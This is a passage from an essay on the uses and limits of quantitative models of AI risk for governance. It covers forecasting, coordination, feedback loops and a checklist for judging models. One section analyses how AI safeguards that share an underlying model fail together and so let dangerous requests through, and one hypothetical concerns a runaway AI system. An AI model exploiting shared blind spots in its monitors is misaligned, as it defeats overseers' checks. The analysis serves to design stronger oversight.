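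This is a serious problem for the idea that better communication produces agreement. The participants had time, willing partners and a shared set of questions, yet their beliefs hardly changed. But the institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, which made this a hard test. They also weren't negotiating over a policy. Both groups might have accepted a law requiring independent evaluations, since the worried group would expect the evaluations to reveal a danger and the sceptics would expect them to show there was none. In California, too, people could support partial removal for different reasons, such as saving money or protecting fish.

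### Two other diagnoses

Two papers from 2026 attribute coordination failures to something other than how people represent their beliefs. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), published by the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that international governance has failed because of the political economy of AI, not a lack of foresight. The United States has little reason to accept limits on an industry it leads, and China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' models. Governments are also weak compared with the companies. The paper cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, whereas the EU allocated €1 billion to enforcing and implementing its AI Act.

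If they are right, the main obstacle is conflicting interests, and governments might understand each other's beliefs perfectly and still refuse to sign. A model could help in a more limited way, by searching for bargains that leave each government better off by its own standards, as the shared savings did for some of the parties in California. If the search finds none, negotiators learn that they need to change the payoffs before they argue about wording.

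Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to change the payoffs. They point out that the Chernobyl disaster led to international conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked, and that the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new rules for banks. In the game above, a crisis could convince both players at once that early release is dangerous, which a modeller would struggle to do. The examples are somewhat biased towards their argument, because crises that led to no lasting rules attract less attention. Wilkinson and colleagues also cite the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning and acknowledge that crises often produce bad governance.

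They therefore want governments to draft treaties now that they could adopt quickly, and to agree on the conditions that would trigger emergency powers. Models would help because an analyst could use them to check whether a draft treaty's trigger would work in a financial collapse, a mistake by an autonomous weapon and a loss of control over an AI system. There would be little time to find these faults after a crisis.

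Wilkinson and colleagues also allow shared models a larger role than their main claim suggests. They write that international agreements can't go ahead without shared basic assessments of risk, and they count disagreement over basic facts among the barriers. But they add that trust in scientific institutions has fallen and that countries dispute what counts as credible evidence. A model from an American university might once have passed as neutral in a negotiation about seabed mining, but it is less likely to in a contest between the United States and China over AI. Who builds the model may therefore matter as much as what is in it.

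Leading AI companies publish policies that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and when they would hold back a system. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that these policies include too little about how companies, cloud providers and governments would respond together to a disaster if prevention failed. Preparing costs each organisation money while everyone shares the benefits, so each has a reason to leave it to the others.

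Mengesha proposes advance commitments, shared procedures and permanent venues where the organisations can work together. The main proposal is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible emergencies, and each organisation would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it would commit. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. An organisation could lose a bond if it failed to act when the conditions in its plan were met.

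In a hypothetical case, an AI company plans to shut down a runaway system once its cloud provider confirms unusual activity, while the provider plans to investigate once the company reports a problem. Each plan looks sensible alone, but in an emergency each organisation would wait for the other. Anyone who read the two plans side by side could see the fault, even if the company and the provider disagreed about how likely such an emergency was.

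This is nearly the reverse of Meyer's approach. Mengesha considers worldwide agreement on threat models unrealistic and asks organisations to share their intended responses instead of their probabilities. In the stag hunt, intended responses are more useful to share because the decision depends on p, the chance that the other side will cooperate. The registry could begin with a few willing organisations in one country. The idea is untested, and Mengesha admits that organisations may file plans they can't or won't carry out and that companies may influence the choice of scenarios.

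Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to contribute enough money between them to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know where the threshold for disaster lay, cooperation collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. An accurate model of AI risk would show that nobody knows where the threshold is. Presenting that uncertainty clearly might be right, but it might also make agreement harder.

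Modelling could support a registry in more modest ways. The methods for testing strategies across many futures could generate unfamiliar emergency scenarios for the library, and a simulation could run all the filed plans together to find combinations that fail. The plans would also help modellers, who now guess how companies and governments would react. Regular drills would show how closely the organisations followed their filed plans.

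## What these models cannot show and how to judge one

Drills could test modellers' guesses about how organisations behave, but nothing similar can test the probability of an AI catastrophe, because none has happened.

### Probabilities without a track record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not act on estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. They reason that a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and they think nobody can justify these estimates.

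An insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's accident risk with records of similar drivers, but there is no comparable record for extinction from AI. Researchers have tried using animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as comparisons, but neither shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low risk estimate, but one that applies only to today's technology.

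A good theory can make up for missing records. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can work out how often larger ones should occur. AI risk depends on technical progress and politics, for which nobody has an equally reliable theory.

Without records or a theory, people have to rely on the forecaster's judgement, which they might trust if the forecaster had a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any track record could be long enough. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. A second also knows it but never forecasts below 1 per cent, and so reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster would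 score better. It would take so many because the second forecaster's habit affects only one forecast in a hundred and barely changes the score on those.

The number is so large partly because the two forecasters judge different events, most of them fairly likely. If both judged the same events, and the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1 per cent, roughly a thousand events would be enough. Testing people on rare events is therefore possible in principle, but finding a thousand that resemble losing control of AI is harder.

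The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives early results from a forecasting tournament held in 2022. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. So far, 38 of the 172 questions have answers. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of that happening by then, while experts had given 8.6 per cent. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, so they did not underestimate progress in every field.

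Participants who did well on these short-term questions were about as worried about long-term risks as the others. We therefore can't use short-term accuracy to choose between the estimates of 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent, though 38 questions may be too few to reveal a weak relationship.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that stated probabilities let people track who has been right about AI progress. Refusing to state one doesn't remove it from the decision either. Suppose a law would cost $2 billion a year and halve the annual chance p of a disaster costing $1 trillion. On cost alone, the law is worth passing if

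0.5 × p × $1,000 billion > $2 billion, so p > 0.4 per cent.

A minister who accepts those figures but rejects the law as too expensive is assuming that the risk is below 0.4 per cent. Writing that assumption down lets other people challenge it, but doesn't make it accurate.

A reader of the essay commented that the uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but that is hard to know if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why those policies shouldn't also have to work well if the risk is high. With that requirement added, their advice is close to searching for a robust strategy.

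Their objection is strongest against a single number used to justify a drastic policy. People don't even agree on what such a number means. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent, which bewildered experts. The objection is weaker against a threshold such as the 0.4 per cent above, because people can discuss which side of it the risk lies on without agreeing on an estimate. If credible estimates fall on both sides, though, the calculation can't settle the decision.

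### RAND's review of forecasting methods

Many models of AI risk depend on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed the methods for predicting this. Language models wrote most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. The review rates each kind of evidence by how consistent and independent it is, which is different from how accurately it predicts a date:

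| Evidence | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | More computing power may not be enough for AGI |
| Investment in AI | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving towards earlier dates | High | Definitions differ and forecasters may share biases |
| Steady gains from larger models | Medium | The pattern may break if methods change |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions matter a lot |
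| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Nobody knows how quickly AI will spread through the economy |

An analyst can therefore put more trust in the claim that forecasts have moved earlier than in any particular predicted year. Even this shift is weaker evidence than it looks, because forecasters and AI companies share social networks and can make the same mistakes.

The wording of a survey question can change the answer by decades. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2025) surveyed AI researchers and found a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

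Few people have tested the models used to forecast when AGI will arrive. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, one of the most influential, compares the computing power needed for AGI with that of the human brain. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude. Sarma and colleagues found thoughtful critiques of Cotra's model but no systematic attempt to reproduce its results. They want independent teams to look for ways such models fail.

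They also recommend treating forecasts the way military planners treat scenarios. Planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. The accuracy of forecasts matters less with this approach, but someone still has to choose the scenarios. CFG notes that foresight for technology governance lacks standard frameworks, so two teams could produce different sets of scenarios and have no accepted way to tell which was better.

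### Feedback, adaptation and sudden change

Bayesian networks leave out feedback loops, a main concern of Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. They treat AI and its surroundings as a complex system, in which many parts interact in ways that make the whole hard to predict. In one of their examples, software predicts house prices, its predictions influence what people pay, and those prices influence its next predictions.

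Leaving out a loop can distort an estimate within a few years. Suppose the chance of a serious AI accident is 20 per cent a year. The chance of at least one accident in three years is then 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. But if companies grow careless after each quiet year, and this adds 10 percentage points to the next year's risk, the chance is

1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.664,

or 66 per cent. A network with yearly copies of its variables can include this reaction. Somebody still has to estimate the 10 points, and yearly copies will miss a reaction that takes only weeks.

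Chains of failures are harder to represent because their size can change abruptly. Kolt and colleagues describe power cuts that cause internet outages, which cause more power cuts. If each failure causes r others on average, and r is below 1, the expected total from one failure is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r).

That is 2 failures when r is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. If r is above 1, failures can keep spreading until something outside the formula stops them. A modeller who studied the system while r was low would badly underestimate the effect of later connecting its parts more closely.

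AI abilities can also improve suddenly. OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, when earlier models had managed 2 per cent. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to resist AI for several years. An analyst can include sudden jumps in a simulation, but not abilities that nobody has thought of.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that companies respond to rules by moving harm elsewhere. For example, a developer might split a high-risk product into several parts that each escape the strictest rules, so compliance rises while the danger stays the same. Paz concludes that better risk models can't solve this and recommends simulating rules before adopting them.

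The paper has no data on how often harm moves in this way, and it overstates its conclusion about models. A network with a copy for each year can include a company's response if the modeller thinks of it. Simulations also depend on the modeller thinking of the response, but they are better at showing how several known responses combine.

Waiting for a better model also risks delaying action until it is less effective. Kolt and colleagues compare AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders does the most good early, before anyone has complete information.

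### When safeguards share a weakness

Developers build many AI products on the same few underlying models, so one flaw can affect all of them. Kolt and colleagues warn that safety failures may therefore happen together, and that an attack on one system may also work on others with a similar design.

Suppose a company uses one AI system to screen users' requests and another to check the answers. Each misses 10 per cent of dangerous cases. If their misses are independent, 1 per cent of dangerous cases (0.1 × 0.1) get past both.

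Now suppose both systems use the same underlying model, which has a blind spot covering 10 per cent of dangerous cases. Each system misses 55 per cent of the cases inside the blind spot and 5 per cent of those outside it. Each still misses 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 10 per cent, overall. But the chance that both miss the same case is

0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.0325,

or 3.25 per cent. The gap widens as the company adds more safeguards with the same weakness:

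| Safeguards | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.9% |

A weaker safeguard of a different kind can be more useful than another good one of the same kind. If a human reviewer misses 40 per cent of dangerous cases but doesn't share the first two systems' blind spot, adding the reviewer lowers the chance that every safeguard misses a dangerous case to 0.0325 × 0.4, or 1.3 per cent. Adding a third AI system that misses only 10 per cent of cases but shares the blind spot lowers it to 1.7 per cent.

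The company wouldn't find the problem by testing each system separately, because each would have the expected failure rate. If it tested both on the same 1,000 dangerous cases, it would see more than 30 joint failures instead of about 10. The joint test works only if its cases include the blind spot, and they may not if the same underlying model helped write them.

### Who controls the model

Whoever chooses a model's variables decides which policies can look useful. For example, the laboratory rules had no effect in the deployment model. People who can't read or change a model's structure depend on those who can, and sliders like MTAIR's help them only partly.

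A party can also get the result it wants without entering any number that looks wrong. Carlsmith's six estimates give a risk of 5.1 per cent. Lowering each estimate by a tenth, for instance from 40 to 36 per cent, reduces the result to 2.7 per cent. Raising each by a tenth, up to a maximum of 100 per cent, increases it to 8.7 per cent. A reviewer could hardly object to any one of these changes, but the higher result is more than three times the lower one.

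Interested parties can influence the evidence before it reaches the modeller. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. This doesn't show that OpenAI misused its access, but an analyst who uses the score should know about the arrangement. The review also warns that wealthy participants can manipulate prediction markets on distant questions, where few people trade.

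The best protection against one side tuning the model to get the result it wants is for the parties to agree on the model's structure and write down their own inputs before anyone sees the results. If a policy then looks good under both sides' inputs, one side's tuning can't explain the result.

### How models change behaviour and go out of date

A forecast can change what happens if people believe it. Gordon Moore's observation that computer chips were steadily improving became a target for the industry, and he called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Similarly, a model that shows one country close to winning a race to AGI could lead its rival to speed up.

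A warning can have the opposite effect. If a model gives a 30 per cent chance of an accident and companies respond by improving their tests, the accident may never happen and the model may look wrong. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that if we were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the risk of extinction from one would be close to zero, but we would still need to prepare.

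An analyst can estimate AI risk under two stated policies and compare the results without imagining a world with no prevention. The probabilities can therefore be useful even if, as one reader argued, AI risk has no clear baseline without prevention because companies already try to make their products controllable.

Models of AI also go out of date quickly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 339 experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert gave AI a 10 per cent chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, and a 60 per cent chance by 2040.

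On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), independent mathematicians reported the next day that several proof-checking programs had verified the proof. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem.

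Anyone who put the 2040 figure into a model in late 2025 had to replace it within about a year, along with any estimates that depended on it. The 10 per cent estimate may still have been reasonable, because events with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten.

Modellers can limit the damage by dating every input and checking the important ones regularly. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in summer 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040, then asked again in a later survey to see how the answers had changed (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

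### Six questions to ask about a model

An adviser who receives a finished model can learn a lot about it by asking its builders six questions.

1. Who chose the variables? Find out who paid for the work and whether anyone who disagrees with the conclusion helped to design the model. Then try to enter an opponent's view. If it doesn't fit, the model can't compare the two sides fairly.

2. Where did each number come from? Each number should have a date and a label showing whether it is a measurement, an expert's estimate or a language model's guess, since automatic extraction can attach a real number to the wrong variable. Check what the experts were asked as well. The Forecasting Research Institute once reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had actually asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of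 progress. Someone sure that progress would be moderate might still expect a few colleagues to call it rapid. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers thank the institute for correcting the mistake.

3. Which inputs drive the result? Ask for the inputs in order of their effect, then change the top three together in the direction least favourable to the conclusion. If the model treats several safeguards as independent, ask what would happen if they shared a weakness.

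4. What did the builders leave out? They should be able to name harms, reactions and futures that the model doesn't include, especially since a strategy is robust only across the futures somebody chose to test. Pick one company and work out how it would respond to the policy. If nothing in the model would change, the model holds that company's behaviour fixed.

5. What would show that the model is wrong? Some of its variables should have consequences that people can check within a year or two. If there is an earlier version, compare it with what has happened since. A model that fits every possible outcome may still help people organise a discussion, but events can't confirm it.

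6. Which decision would it change? As Sarma and colleagues point out, a 20 per cent chance of some event tells a decision-maker little about whether a given action would alter that chance. Ask what result would lead to a different recommendation. If the answer depends on a policy effect that somebody simply assumed, report the condition instead of the verdict. In the earlier certification example, the adviser could tell the minister that the law would bring the risk below 2 per cent only if it stopped at least 61 per cent of dangerous deployments.
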